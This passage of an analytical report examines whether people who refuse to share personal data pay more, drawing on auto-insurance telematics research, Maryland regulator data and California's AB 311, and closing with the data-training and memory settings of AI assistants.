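Benndorf and colleagues expect more unravelling outside the laboratory than in their game. Their players all chose at once and had to guess what the others would do, whereas real customers can wait and respond to what has already happened. If workers could wait, the worker with 448 points in the table above would see the pay of silent workers fall and would not need to foresee four other purchases. The players also stayed in the same groups of six for fifteen rounds, which gave them a chance to save the cost of the certificates by holding back together. They got their scores by chance, while people who have earned a good record may feel more entitled to be rewarded for it.

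Other features of the game point the opposite way. Players saw the full list of scores, so they knew their exact rank, while a driver rarely knows how her braking compares with her neighbours'. If everyone above her had bought a certificate, a worker with 448 points would gain at most 24 points, about five cents, by buying one too. Larger stakes might make people think harder, but they would also give a firm more reason to choose its terms strategically.

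The experiments cannot show how a firm would set terms for people who decline to share their data. In the Berlin experiment, a formula set the pay of people who stayed silent, and Lin's survey offered a fixed reward instead of a price. Benndorf's employers set wages themselves, but they were participants bidding for one worker at a time, with no losses to recover from other workers and no reason to discourage silence. An insurer can choose the standard premium, the discount and the default together, and can change them after seeing who signs up.

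The games also compress time. Participants in Berlin played fifteen rounds in a session of about an hour. A driver who renews her policy once a year would need fifteen years to get as much practice, and she would usually see only her own bill.

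## What one insurer's records show about monitored and unmonitored drivers

Over time, an insurer's claims records show whether customers who refuse monitoring crash more often than those who accept it. Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) uses the records of a large American insurer, which it does not name. The records cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, during which the insurer introduced optional monitoring. They include what the insurer knew about each customer, the prices it offered, the coverage the customer chose and any later claims. Jin and Vasserman also reconstructed what the insurer's five largest rivals in each state would have charged each customer on the same day.

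The study covers only policies for one driver and one car, sold online or by phone. It focuses on liability cover, which pays other people for harm the driver causes and is required in every state in the study. The average customer was 33, paid $380 for liability cover every six months and made one liability claim in ten years.

### How the programme worked

The insurer offered monitoring only once, when a new customer signed up. It told her that it would record her mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking, but not exactly how these would affect her price. If she accepted, she got a small discount on her first six months no matter how she drove. The discount averaged 4.6% in the three Midwestern states that Jin and Vasserman studied most closely. She then plugged a device into her car for 100 to 150 days.

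At a monitored driver's first renewal, the insurer adjusted her premium to reflect her score, and the adjustment lasted after monitoring ended. The average monitored driver got 7% off, but a bad score could raise the premium. An earlier version of *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2019) reports that the insurer used two price schedules in turn. The first never raised premiums, and the second raised them for about a quarter of monitored drivers.

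Customers who declined monitoring paid the standard price, the same price monitored customers paid before their discounts. At the average premium, they paid about $17 more than monitored customers in the first six months and $27 more in each six months after that.

About 27% of the drivers who started monitoring did not finish. Almost all of them left during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told them what discount to expect and let them drop out without a penalty. Jin and Vasserman count these drivers as unmonitored, reasoning that they changed their minds once they knew their likely result. The dropouts' claims were only 4% lower than those of customers who had declined at the start.

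### Separating selection from changed behaviour

In their first six months, monitored drivers made about 14 fewer claims per 1,000 drivers than unmonitored customers with the same visible characteristics. The gap could come from safer drivers choosing to be monitored or from people driving more carefully while monitored. Jin and Vasserman could separate the two because monitoring was temporary. They could not observe how customers drove before joining the insurer, so they compared each monitored driver's claims during monitoring with her claims afterwards. They then subtracted the change over the same months among unmonitored customers to remove any trend that affected everybody.

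When monitoring ended, the gap of 14 claims shrank by about nine. Changed behaviour therefore explains about 64% of the gap in the first six months, and selection explains the rest.

The reduction of nine claims per 1,000 drivers equals 23% of the claims the monitored drivers made after monitoring ended. The device recorded for only 142 days on average, so Jin and Vasserman calculate that a full six months of monitoring would cut a driver's claims by almost 30%. They checked the method by repeating it in later periods, when the insurer monitored neither group, and found no difference in how the two groups' claims changed.

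The 30% effect applies to drivers who chose monitoring. Drivers who decline may be less able to change how they drive, so Jin and Vasserman expect a smaller effect across all drivers. They also cannot separate the effect of wanting a discount from the effect of being watched.

*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) uses daily driving data from customers who joined a major American insurer between March 2012 and November 2014. After six months of monitoring, these drivers braked hard 21% less often per day than when monitoring began, but they drove just as many miles. Younger drivers improved faster than older ones, and women more than men. Drivers also improved more in states with "no-fault" insurance, where premiums are typically higher, which suggests that they were responding to money as well as to the beeping device. The researchers had no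 records from before the device was installed, and drivers may already have been driving more carefully than usual when monitoring began.

Monitoring may also teach people to drive better permanently. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, in *Privacy Concerns, Economic Benefits, and Consumer Decisions*, report that the improvement in their earlier study persisted after monitoring ended. If Jin and Vasserman's drivers also kept some of their new habits, part of the gap the researchers attribute to selection would be due to learning. Jin and Vasserman tested for learning using drivers' earlier speeding violations and found no evidence of it.

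### How much a refusal reveals

In the second six months, after monitoring had ended, drivers who had completed it made 22% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers. Their scores predicted claims much better than the fact that they had joined. The best-scoring fifth made 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the worst-scoring fifth made 40% more. Many people who shared their data were therefore riskier to insure than the average person who refused.

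The 22% may overstate the gap. Among customers who stayed with the insurer for at least 18 months, unmonitored drivers made about 44 claims per 1,000 drivers in each six-month period after monitoring, and drivers who had finished monitoring made about 39, or 11% fewer. This sample leaves out customers who switched insurers. A claim raised a customer's premium by 10% to 50%, so some of the riskiest unmonitored drivers may have left. In *Discussion of “Buying Data from Consumers”*, his slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference, Collard-Wexler (2019) asked whether limiting the sample to customers who stayed was a problem, and also asked about the 27% who dropped out.

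With either figure, refusal is weak evidence of bad driving, because only about 10% to 20% of new customers finished monitoring. If 15% finish and make 22% fewer claims than the rest, the rest make only 3.4% more claims per person than the average for all new customers. If finishers make 11% fewer claims, the rest make only 1.7% more. By comparison, in the earlier example of drivers who cost between $200 and $1,800 a year, the first round of sharing raised the decliners' average cost by 40%.

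### Why so few people joined

At the average premium, a monitored driver saved about $44 in her first year. To find out why most customers passed this up, Jin and Vasserman built a model of each customer's choices, including insurer, level of cover and monitoring. The model accounts for her risk, her dislike of uncertain premiums and the discounts she could expect. Fewer people joined than the money alone would predict, and in the model a dislike of monitoring explains the difference. The average driver would need to gain $93, or 12% of a year's premium, to accept monitoring.

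The model predicted that 15.6% of eligible customers would finish monitoring, and 15.3% did. Jin and Vasserman also tested it on customers they had left out of the estimation, who arrived after one state raised its minimum level of cover. It predicted 17.9% for this group, and the true figure was 17.6%. Collard-Wexler asked whether the model had captured the effect of the higher minimum or whether little had changed.

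Like the privacy cost in the earlier examples, the $93 reflects the trouble of making a decision and any mistaken beliefs about the programme, as well as concern about privacy. The same customers passed up an average of $284 a year by not moving to a cheaper insurer, so some may have ignored the monitoring discount because they did not want to think about insurance.

The estimated dislike of monitoring varies fairly little, with half of all drivers between $80 and $105. But in the model, this dislike can depend only on risk and on recorded traits such as age and education, and any other difference between people counts as general noise. The narrow range therefore does not show that people feel much the same about surveillance, and Lin's smartwatch experiment suggests that their feelings differ.

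In theory, either careful or reckless drivers could mind monitoring more. Jin and Vasserman find that drivers who are riskier than they look on paper dislike it more, even after allowing for the smaller discounts they can expect. By their estimates, a driver twice as risky as an otherwise identical one would need about $17 more to accept monitoring. A refusal is therefore a somewhat stronger sign of risk than it would be if drivers considered only the discounts. The reason need not be privacy, since a driver who usually speeds has to make more effort when monitored.

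Soleymanian and colleagues estimated a similar cost from records of 135,540 new customers in 15 states. The insurer never raised a premium because of monitoring, and its permanent discounts averaged 12%. About 30% of customers joined, and about 64% of those kept the device for the full six months, so about 19% of all new customers finished, close to Jin and Vasserman's range. They estimate that joining cost a customer the equivalent of $151 and that each half-month of monitoring cost another $18. By that estimate, joining and completing six months cost a customer about $369, four times Jin and Vasserman's figure.

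Much of the difference probably comes from how far ahead the drivers in each model look. Jin and Vasserman assume that drivers consider only the first year. Soleymanian and colleagues assume that drivers count on discounts for up to five years, allowing for the chance that they will leave the insurer. Someone who turns down five years of discounts must dislike monitoring more than someone who turns down one year of them. If Jin and Vasserman's drivers were also thinking beyond the first year, the true figure is higher than $93.

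Soleymanian and colleagues also found signs that the loss of privacy is part of the cost of joining. In June 2013 the insurer announced that it would not store customers' location data. The share of new customers who joined rose from 28.9% in April and May to 30.3% in June and July, compared with a rise from 27.4% to 27.8% the year before. In their model, the announcement cut the cost of joining by the equivalent of about $9 and raised the number of people who joined by about 10%. Almost all the other big insurers made similar changes around the same time, during a public debate about location tracking, so the announcement may not explain the whole increase.

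In December 2013 the retailer Target disclosed a theft of card data affecting as many as 40 million shoppers. The insurer was not involved, but the share of its monitored customers who dropped out soon after their 75th day, when they first learned their updated discount, rose from 14.5% to 15.6%. The year before, that share had fallen slightly over the same weeks. The breach had no clear effect on how many people joined monitoring.

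### Whether refusing became more expensive

The insurer introduced monitoring at different times in different states, so Jin and Vasserman, in the 2019 version of their paper, could compare customers who arrived in the year before with those who arrived in the year after. Prices for unmonitored customers did not rise, and there was no sign that their average claims had risen by more than 2%. This fits the small effect expected from take-up of 10% to 20%. At least in the first year, people who declined were therefore worse off than monitored drivers, but not measurably worse off than they would have been without the program.

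Part of the explanation is that few people joined. Collard-Wexler suggested another, which is that insurers already know so much about their customers that monitoring adds little. The programme's design would also have slowed unravelling even if prices had risen. The insurer never repeated its offer to anyone who had turned it down, so only new customers could have responded to a higher price by sharing their data.

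Regulators may also have affected the insurer's pricing. State commissioners must approve monitoring programmes, and Jin and Vasserman say the insurer kept the standard price unchanged mainly because some commissioners disliked any price increase. If so, the records don't show what the insurer would have charged without that constraint.

The 2019 version also simulates what would happen if nobody disliked being monitored and prices stayed the same. The share of the insurer's customers who joined the monitoring program would rise to 61.3%, which is consistent with the theory for low privacy costs. The safest drivers would leave the unmonitored groups at this insurer and its rivals, and Jin and Vasserman say these groups could eventually unravel. They warn elsewhere against applying their estimates to a market with much more monitoring than they observed, so the 61.3% figure is only illustrative.

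### Who gained

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme produced a total gain of $13.30 per driver per year compared with having no monitoring. Consumers gained $11.60 and the insurer $7.90, while its rivals lost $6.20 as some of their safer customers left. Without the improvement in driving, the total gain would have been $4.80, so safer driving accounts for 64% of the $13.30. The 64% given earlier is a separate figure, which measured the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers.

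The dollar amounts look too large to be averages over the whole market. Safer driving accounts for about $8.50 of the gain per driver, but only 3% of drivers in the simulated market had monitoring, so each monitored driver would have to produce a gain of about $283. The average customer's liability claims cost $164 every six months, and a 30% reduction in those claims would save $49. The amounts make more sense as averages over the insurer's own customers. About 15% of them had monitoring, so the gain from safer driving would be about $57 per monitored driver.

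These estimates assume that prices for unmonitored drivers stay the same, as they did in the data. This assumption rules out any harm to drivers who decline monitoring, so any loss of safe drivers from the unmonitored group reduces insurers' profits instead.

### Prices the insurer could have charged

Jin and Vasserman then simulate an insurer that sets its own prices. It can charge drivers who decline monitoring extra for the first six months, offer a discount to those who join, and decide how much renewal prices reflect what it learns. The last column of the table shows the results when the insurer must also share its monitoring records with rivals.

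| | Actual prices | Most profitable prices | Records shared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharge for declining | 0% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Renewal discount for a driver who now gets 10% | 10% | 8% | 11.4% |
| Drivers in the market with monitoring | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Insurer's yearly profit per driver | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Consumers' yearly gain per driver, compared with actual prices | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |

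The 1.6% comes from the table of results in both the 2019 and 2021 versions, but the text of both gives 0.8%.

At the average premium, the most profitable surcharge for declining is about $10, and the discount for joining is about $84. In the first six months, a driver who declines would pay about $94 more than one who accepts. Only about $10 of that gap is an increase over what she would have paid under the actual prices, so almost all of the pressure to share comes from the discount.

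A surcharge on drivers who decline monitoring brings in more money from those who stay and pushes some to accept monitoring, but it also sends others to rival insurers. In one typical state, the insurer charged an average of $335 for a basic level of cover, and its five main rivals charged between $263 and $511. The average driver needs $93 to put up with monitoring, so a surcharge of $10 or $20 would persuade few people to accept it, while customers with a cheaper quote could leave. A much larger surcharge would drive away too many customers to be worthwhile. Safe drivers who accept monitoring are less likely to leave at renewal, because no other insurer knows how safe they are. The insurer can therefore recover the cost of a large discount later by passing on less of the savings from what it has learned.

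In the model, nothing limits the surcharge if the insurer has no rivals. Drivers must have liability cover, so a single insurer could keep raising the price for people who declined monitoring until everyone accepted it. This would work like the $1,000 price for refusing in Strausz's example of the software firm. In reality, some people would give up driving or drive uninsured, and regulators would probably step in, so the result is not a prediction. In the 2019 version, Jin and Vasserman use the same reasoning to suggest why Google and Facebook obtained far more consent to targeted advertising than smaller competitors after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. The two companies' services are valuable, but users may also have consented because they had poor alternatives.

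NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the study, reports that profit-maximising prices would raise the total gain from monitoring from about $13 to about $21 per driver. That total includes the insurer's profits, and the average gain to consumers obscures the effect on people who decline monitoring, who would pay the surcharge and receive none of the discounts.

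### Sharing the records with rivals

Privacy laws increasingly let people take their data to another company. This could help drivers, because an insurer that alone knows who is safe can charge safe drivers more than they cost to insure. In the simulation, rivals that can see the records offer renewal discounts 81% larger than the insurer's current ones. The insurer has to raise its own renewal discount in response, from 8% to 11.4% in the table.

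The insurer knows that rivals will take many of its safest customers, so it has less reason to pay people to join. It cuts the discount for joining from 22.1% to 8.3%, fewer drivers accept, and consumers gain less than they would under the most profitable prices. Jin and Vasserman conclude that an insurer should keep its records to itself for a limited time, as with a patent, and then share them.

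Whether shared records help consumers depends on which prices they are compared with. Consumers are $2.50 a year worse off with shared records than with the most profitable prices, but $2.20 better off than with the prices the insurer actually charged. People who decline are better off with shared records than with the most profitable prices, because the surcharge is smaller, but worse off than with the actual prices, which had no surcharge.

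The simulation also uses a simplified version of rivals' behaviour, in which they may use the shared records to set renewal prices for monitored drivers but cannot change their standard prices or start their own monitoring programmes. It assumes that customers see no difference between insurers except price, because Jin and Vasserman had no records of the rivals' customers.

### A market with one programme

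In the three states used in the simulations, no other insurer offered monitoring until the second half of 2016. Jin and Vasserman believe that similar programmes at other insurers would not change their results much, because so few drivers joined this one. That is reasonable as long as take-up stays low.

If take-up of monitoring were high, competition between insurers would give drivers who decline much less protection. The insurer in the simulation keeps its surcharge small because a driver who refuses monitoring can buy cover from a company that still pools careful and risky drivers. If every company had a programme and most careful drivers had joined one, unmonitored customers would be riskier everywhere and standard prices would be higher. A driver who refused would save less by switching, so each insurer could charge her more before she left.

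## Telematics across the market: premiums, surveys and law

Jin and Vasserman's records end in 2016, when few of the insurer's customers had a monitor and its rivals had hardly begun monitoring. Many more American drivers share their data now. Carrier Management's *What if your car insurance reflected how you actually drive* (2026) reports an industry count of more than 21 million policyholders sharing driving data with their insurer in 2024, up 28% a year since 2018, which implies about five million in 2018. EMARKETER's *Telematics Insurance 2026* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey by the loan-comparison site LendingTree, in which 78% of American consumers knew of such programmes and 26% had enrolled in one. The 2,000 respondents were not a random sample, so those percentages are rough.

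Many of the remaining drivers were never offered usage-based insurance, which is priced partly on monitored driving, so not all of them are decliners. InsuranceNewsNet's *Rate pressure, customer churn set stage for auto insurance upheaval in 2026* reports that 17% of insurers offered it in 2025, down from a peak of 22% in 2023. The 17% is probably the share of shoppers who received an offer rather than of insurers, since 43% of the car insurers reporting to Maryland's regulator in 2023 already collected telematics data. In Britain, a survey by the telematics supplier IMS found that only 45% of drivers had heard of usage-based insurance. Two-thirds said their insurer had not offered it at their last renewal, according to Insurance Business' *UK insurers warned privacy concerns are stalling telematics pricing adoption*.

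An insurer that offers a driver telematics knows if the driver refused, but a rival quoting for the same driver a year later does not know whether the driver refused or never had an offer. This gives people who decline some protection, which shrinks as offers become routine. DeLong (2025), in *Insurance Companies Claim Telematics Will Save You Money on Auto Insurance*, notes that some online quote forms now include telematics by default, so a shopper has to refuse it deliberately.

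### From discounts to surcharges

The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied began with a programme that could only lower premiums and later switched to one that could also raise them. Other large insurers now have programmes that can also raise premiums. Progressive said that 20% of its monitored customers face an increase, according to *Watch Where You're Going*, a Consumer Federation of America paper (Heller and DeLong, 2021). By 2025, as noted earlier, Progressive was one of five large insurers that raised premiums for poor scores, while five others said they only gave discounts.

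A discount-only programme can still raise a customer's bill. Many insurers give new participants a discount for joining and later remove it, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Clarification of Requirements for Insurers’ Use of Telematics Programs* (2025), a letter to Maryland's insurance regulator. The regulator treats the removal as a premium increase, and insurers must notify the customer.

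Surcharges on drivers with poor scores can help pay for other drivers' discounts, which leaves less for decliners to cover. But surcharges also deter drivers who expect a poor score, so the group that declines becomes riskier. In LendingTree's survey, the most common worry about telematics was a higher premium or a smaller discount, named by 22%. Another 20% worried that insurers would share or sell the data, and 16% that insurers would learn too much about where they go. The worry about price fits the unravelling argument best, although a careful driver may share it if she fears that the app will score her wrongly.

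Some insurers sell only monitored cover. Maryland law forbids insurers to require monitoring as a condition of cover, with exceptions. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Senate Bill 351* (2026), the regulator's testimony on a bill to tighten the rules, says that prominent carmakers and several smaller technology-based insurers require monitoring. A driver who refuses has to buy a policy from another insurer.

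### What Maryland's regulator found

Maryland was the first state to research how telematics programmes affect premiums, according to DeLong. In December 2024 its regulator surveyed 18 insurers, which together wrote 80.9% of the state's car insurance in 2023. Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) covers the 16 that had a programme. The number of policies enrolled with them rose about 45%, from 208,833 in 2021 to 303,845 in 2023. Most of the growth came in 2022. Enrolment grew by less than 9% in 2023, when 13.2% of these insurers' policies were in a programme.

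At renewal in 2023, the telematics score lowered the premium on about 31% of enrolled policies, raised it on about 24% and made no difference to about 45%. These percentages exclude some 40,000 policies in programmes that never change premiums at renewal. If those policies are counted as unchanged, the score lowered 27% of premiums and raised 20%.

The regulator's figures do not support its conclusion that enrolling gave a driver only about a 31% chance of a lower premium. They appear to cover changes at one renewal. In many programmes a score stays fixed until the driver asks for new monitoring, so someone who earned a discount in 2021 and still has it could be counted as unchanged. Others counted as unchanged joined during 2023 and had not yet reached a renewal. The figures also omit people who cancelled their policy or left the programme that year, and drivers with poor scores had the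 most reason to leave.

The regulator did not ask how large the changes were. Consumer Watchdog's *Do Policyholders Want Car Premiums To Be Determined By Secret AI?* says that premiums rose by over 40% for nearly a quarter of enrolled drivers, but the 40% figure is not in the survey. It seems to come from a later Maryland workgroup, which reported increases from 0.4% to 42.5%, according to Bailey's *Last Holdout*, an article for the insurance-comparison site Insurify. The drivers whose premiums rose in the survey include people whose premiums barely moved.

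The sizes of the premium changes also matter to people outside the programmes. The scores lowered 82,170 premiums and raised 62,233. If the average increase was about a third larger than the average cut, the two cancelled out and other customers had nothing to cover. If both averaged $100, the insurers took in about $2 million less, or about $1 for each of the nearly two million policies that were not enrolled. The true figure could be higher, because this leaves out discounts for joining and any discounts carried over from earlier years. But with 13% of policies enrolled, the scores probably did not cost other customers much.

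The survey compares participants only with themselves, so it cannot show whether anyone paid a penalty for declining. When one driver on a shared policy refuses monitoring, most of the insurers surveyed give that person a neutral score and average it with the other drivers' scores. A couple in which one driver earns 20% off and the other refuses would get about 10% off. Refusal therefore doesn't count as a sign of bad driving in these formulas. But a decliner with a neutral score pays the standard premium, and the regulator did not ask how insurers set that premium.

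### What has happened to standard premiums

None of these figures isolates the effect of telematics on people who decline. Jin and Vasserman offer better evidence by comparing the years before and after one insurer's launch. They found no increase for unmonitored customers, but their comparison covers a single company and only the first year.

Rising premiums are a poor guide to whether data sharing raises costs for drivers who decline. Bailey reports that the average cost of full cover in California rose by nearly 53% between January 2021 and mid-2026, although insurers there cannot price on driving behaviour. Repairs, inflation and a rise in severe accidents were enough to cause that. At current levels of take-up, the effect of safe drivers leaving the standard group would be far smaller. If the 13.2% of Maryland policies in a programme produced 22% fewer claims than the rest, as monitored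 drivers did in Jin and Vasserman's data, the rest would cost about 3% more to insure than the average policy. That would be very hard to see among the other increases. If half of all drivers enrolled and the gap in claims stayed the same, the rest would cost about 12% more than average.

The best place to look would therefore be one with high take-up, and Italy is the obvious candidate. By around 2020, its insurance supervisor, IVASS, was reporting that roughly a fifth of private car policies came with a "black box" recorder, and more than half in the provinces of Naples and Caserta. But comparing premiums within Naples would not settle the question. Premiums there were high before the recorders arrived, and insurers also use the recorders to check suspicious claims, so a driver who refuses one may look like a fraud risk as well as a bad driver. A fair test would track the standard premium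 in provinces where take-up rose quickly and in similar provinces where it did not.

British insurers have used phone-based telematics mainly with young drivers, who face some of the highest premiums. *The biggest UBI regulation of the decade may arrive in California* (2026), from PTOLEMUS, a consultancy that favours telematics, cites Britain and Italy as places where monitoring has reduced risk. That evidence covers drivers who accept monitoring and doesn't show what the others pay. IMS wants the British government to cut the tax on telematics policies for young drivers. Such a cut would widen the price gap between young drivers who share their data and those who refuse, even if the refusers' bills stayed the same.

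### Drivers recorded without agreeing

Comparisons between monitored and unmonitored customers assume that insurers have no driving records for the unmonitored group. That assumption has become less safe. Heller and DeLong report that General Motors, Honda and Hyundai had agreed to supply driving data for a product that the data company Verisk sold to insurers, and that Ford had made a similar agreement with Arity, a subsidiary of Allstate.

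In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of using a misleading sign-up process to enrol car buyers in a feature called Smart Driver. According to the complaint, the company recorded drivers' locations as often as every three seconds, along with hard braking and speeding, and sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set premiums or refuse cover. General Motors had stopped these sales in 2024. It settled the case, and an order that became final in January 2026 bans it from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

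Texas sued Allstate and Arity in January 2025. The state alleged that Arity had paid the makers of ordinary phone apps to include its tracking software, collected driving data on more than 45 million Americans and sold it to insurers. Allstate replied that people had consented and that Arity had followed the law.

A driver in either position can't usefully be counted as a decliner. She may have turned down her insurer's programme, but the insurer learns nothing from her refusal if it can buy the record she withheld. She can pay more for a poor score without ever having received the discount for joining. She also won't drive more safely in response to a monitor she doesn't know about, and safer driving produced most of the gain in Jin and Vasserman's estimates. Researchers who used insurers' records from these years would also have to check which "unmonitored" customers were really unmonitored.

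Some people are recorded because of someone else's choice. Several insurers in Maryland said that the policyholder decides whether to install a device in the car, and that the device then collects data on anyone who drives the car. An adult can also consent for a teenager on the policy.

Insurers have tried to separate their own programmes from the carmakers' conduct. In a letter quoted in a California Senate analysis that CalMatters reproduces, they wrote that covert collection would be illegal under any programme the state allowed. The same analysis reports that American border and immigration agencies have demanded vehicle locations from General Motors' OnStar service and two other tracking companies, which is another reason to refuse tracking that has nothing to do with driving.

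### California's exception

California is the only state where insurers cannot use driving behaviour to set premiums. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, they must rely mainly on a driver's safety record, yearly mileage and years of experience, in that order. The safety record comes from the Department of Motor Vehicles, which logs traffic convictions and crashes that were mainly the driver's fault. Drivers with a good record get at least 20% off. The state's insurance commissioner must approve insurers' rates in advance.

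California insurers have been able to verify mileage with a device since 2009 if the customer agrees, but Heller and DeLong note that insurers may not collect anything else. According to the California Senate's *Telematics, Auto Insurance, and California* (2025), the insurance commissioner could allow telematics as an additional rating factor by regulation, but no commissioner has done so. Californians can therefore keep their braking data private without paying more than drivers who would share theirs.

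AB 311, described earlier, would have changed that. Its author, Assemblymember Tina McKinnor, first proposed the idea in a separate bill, which she withdrew before its first hearing. She then put the text into AB 311, which the Assembly had already passed as a measure about tenants taking in people at risk of homelessness, so the Assembly never voted on the telematics proposal.

Besides its ban on penalising people who decline, the California Legislature's bill set rules for people who accept. They would have to opt in by signing a separate notice. Insurers could record only speeding, dangerous braking, failures to stop and frequent lane changes. After at least 30 days, a driver could review her data before it affected her premium, then accept the rating, delete the data and try once more, or leave. Any quote for a monitored policy would have to include the price of an equivalent traditional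 policy.

Supporters argued mainly that the bill would improve safety. Kellie Montalvo, whose son died after a driver who had been texting hit his bicycle, told senators that it would save lives, according to a CalMatters story in the Long Beach Post. Damian Kevitt, a cyclist who lost a leg in a crash and whose road-safety group sponsored the bill, cited two studies in which drivers used their phones less when they could earn money for doing so. The insurance industry had backed both studies, but their results agree with Jin and Vasserman's finding that monitored drivers have fewer crashes.

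The bill's text also argues that relying on conviction records is unfair because they depend on where the police patrol. It cites a study in which neighbourhoods with more non-white residents had more speeding stops, after allowing for how fast people drove. Telematics could also help someone with old tickets show that she now drives carefully. PTOLEMUS blames the limits on pricing for California's high share of uninsured drivers, 17%. It gives no evidence that telematics would bring those drivers back into insurance, and some of them would presumably score badly.

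The state's Department of Insurance opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. It objected that an insurer would be responsible for a data supplier's violations only if it knew about them, which would give insurers a reason not to look. It also objected that scoring models would be confidential, even though Proposition 103 makes rate information public. The July version partly addressed the first objection by holding insurers responsible for violations they should reasonably have known about. It kept the models confidential, but insurers would have had to show them to the commissioner.

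Consumer Federation of America's *Oppose AB 311* (2026) also criticizes the bill for not requiring insurers to test their scores for racial bias. It warns that a driver who had never had a crash or ticket could lose her 20% discount after her first term with a telematics policy, because her score would then decide whether she kept it. She could apparently get it back by returning to traditional rating, if she noticed the loss in time.

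Another objection was that scores would penalize people who work night shifts. The July version largely resolved this by barring data on when and where people drove. It did less for drivers with old cars or no smartphone, because insurers could still turn them away for not meeting reasonable technical requirements.

On 13 August 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill, which ended its chances for the year. Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again* (2026) quotes Senator Roger Niello, who thought cost was the likely reason. The department expected to need 14 more staff and $2 million to $4 million a year. An insurers' lobbyist said talks over the department's objections had nearly succeeded. Jane Kim, then a candidate for insurance commissioner, said she was sceptical of the idea, mainly because of the data it would collect.

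### Could a no-penalty clause hold down the standard premium?

The consumer groups' most important argument about decliners concerned the standard premium. Bailey reports Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's warning that insurers might inflate it, so that people on low incomes would have to accept tracking to afford compulsory cover. Consumer Watchdog accepted that the bill barred direct penalties, but said that those who declined might still pay more than those who agreed. PTOLEMUS answers, correctly, that monitoring would stay optional, but this doesn't address what refusing would cost.

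The standard premium could also rise without any intent to inflate it. In the earlier example, twenty of an insurer's sixty drivers share their data and cost $800 each, while the forty who decline cost $1,100 on average. An insurer that applied for a standard premium of $1,100 would be charging its traditional customers what they cost as a group, not adding a surcharge for refusing. A person who had never heard of the programme would pay the same rate.

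Proposition 103 would give the insurer a good argument for the increase, because it prohibits inadequate rates as well as excessive ones. The commissioner could reply that rates only have to be adequate across all the insurer's customers. She could then keep the standard premium at $1,000, but that would limit what sharers could save.

| Rule for the standard premium | Effect of monitoring on driving | Sharer pays | Decliner pays |
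|---|---|---|---|
| Each group pays its own claims | None | $800 | $1,100 |
| Each group pays its own claims | Sharers' claims fall by $100 | $700 | $1,100 |
| Stays at $1,000 | None | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stays at $1,000 | Sharers' claims fall by $100 | $900 | $1,000 |

If the standard premium cannot rise and the insurer has to cover its claims, it can afford a discount only as large as the amount that monitoring saves. Telematics would then lose most of its appeal to careful drivers, who pay $400 less by sharing than by declining in the second row but only $100 less in the last row. Those who dislike being watched would be less likely to join, and some crashes that monitoring would have prevented would happen. A legislature that promises careful drivers large discounts and promises decliners that nothing will change for them is relying on a large improvement in driving, or on insurers accepting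 less profit.

AB 311 did not specify what the standard premium should be compared with, so the commissioner would have had to choose between these rules in each rate decision. Regulators helped to keep the standard price steady at the insurer Jin and Vasserman studied, but take-up there was low, so this cost the insurer little. It would cost much more if half of all drivers were enrolled.

The clause would have worked better against other penalties. It would have stopped an insurer from charging extra to someone who tried monitoring, looked at her score and left, even though leaving then is stronger evidence of how she drives than never joining. It would also have made it harder to add a charge unrelated to claims, such as the 2.7% surcharge in Jin and Vasserman's simulation of the most profitable prices. The insurer could still have tried to hide such a charge in the standard premium, but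 the commissioner could have compared that premium with the claims of unmonitored customers.

The rule requiring a traditional price next to every telematics quote would have shown shoppers the relative penalty but not the absolute one. The commissioner would have had to estimate the absolute penalty, for example by asking insurers for their traditional customers' claims in the years before and after launch, with new customers listed separately.

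Competition makes a frozen premium harder to maintain. An insurer that sold only monitored policies would have no decliners to subsidise, so it could charge the careful drivers in the example $800 and leave the other drivers to its rivals. AB 311 would have forbidden insurers to require monitoring, which would have ruled out the kind of company Maryland's regulator describes. But a new insurer could still offer a traditional policy at a price few people would accept. It would have no earlier standard premium to freeze, so the commissioner would have to decide what its unmonitored customers should pay before the insurer had any.

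## Evidence from AI services and personal AI agents

People who refuse to share data with an AI service mostly lose features, and that loss is harder to measure than an insurance premium. The companies behind the main assistants ask permission to train future models on users' chats, to remember users from one chat to the next, and to read their mail, files and calendars.

### What refusing costs now

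OpenAI trains on the conversations of ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro users unless they switch off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, users who switch it off keep their chat history, and memory has its own setting. Even with the setting off, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, and on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work.

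Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users of Claude until 8 October 2025 to decide whether the company could train on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude, but they could refuse and still use it. Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user refuses, and may keep them for up to five years if the user agrees. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a user who agrees and later changes her mind can keep her chats out of future training, but not out of a training run already in progress or a finished model.

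Users who refuse training have lost the most on Google's Gemini. Until November 2026 a single setting, Keep Activity, controlled both saved history and training, and it was on by default for adults. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) notes that Google's help pages drew no distinction between free and paying users. In July 2026 Google said that users who turned the setting off would lose their saved chats and Gemini's connections to Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Maps, Photos, YouTube and Spotify, among other services. On 17 November, *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reported that an update would let users refuse training and keep their history. The update was due to reach everyone over the following weeks.

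| What the user refuses | What she loses | Could the company provide it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ChatGPT or Claude chats | Nothing that OpenAI or Anthropic lists | – |
| Memory of earlier chats, in any assistant | Answers that draw on those chats | No |
| Access to her mail, in any assistant | Answers that draw on her mail | No |
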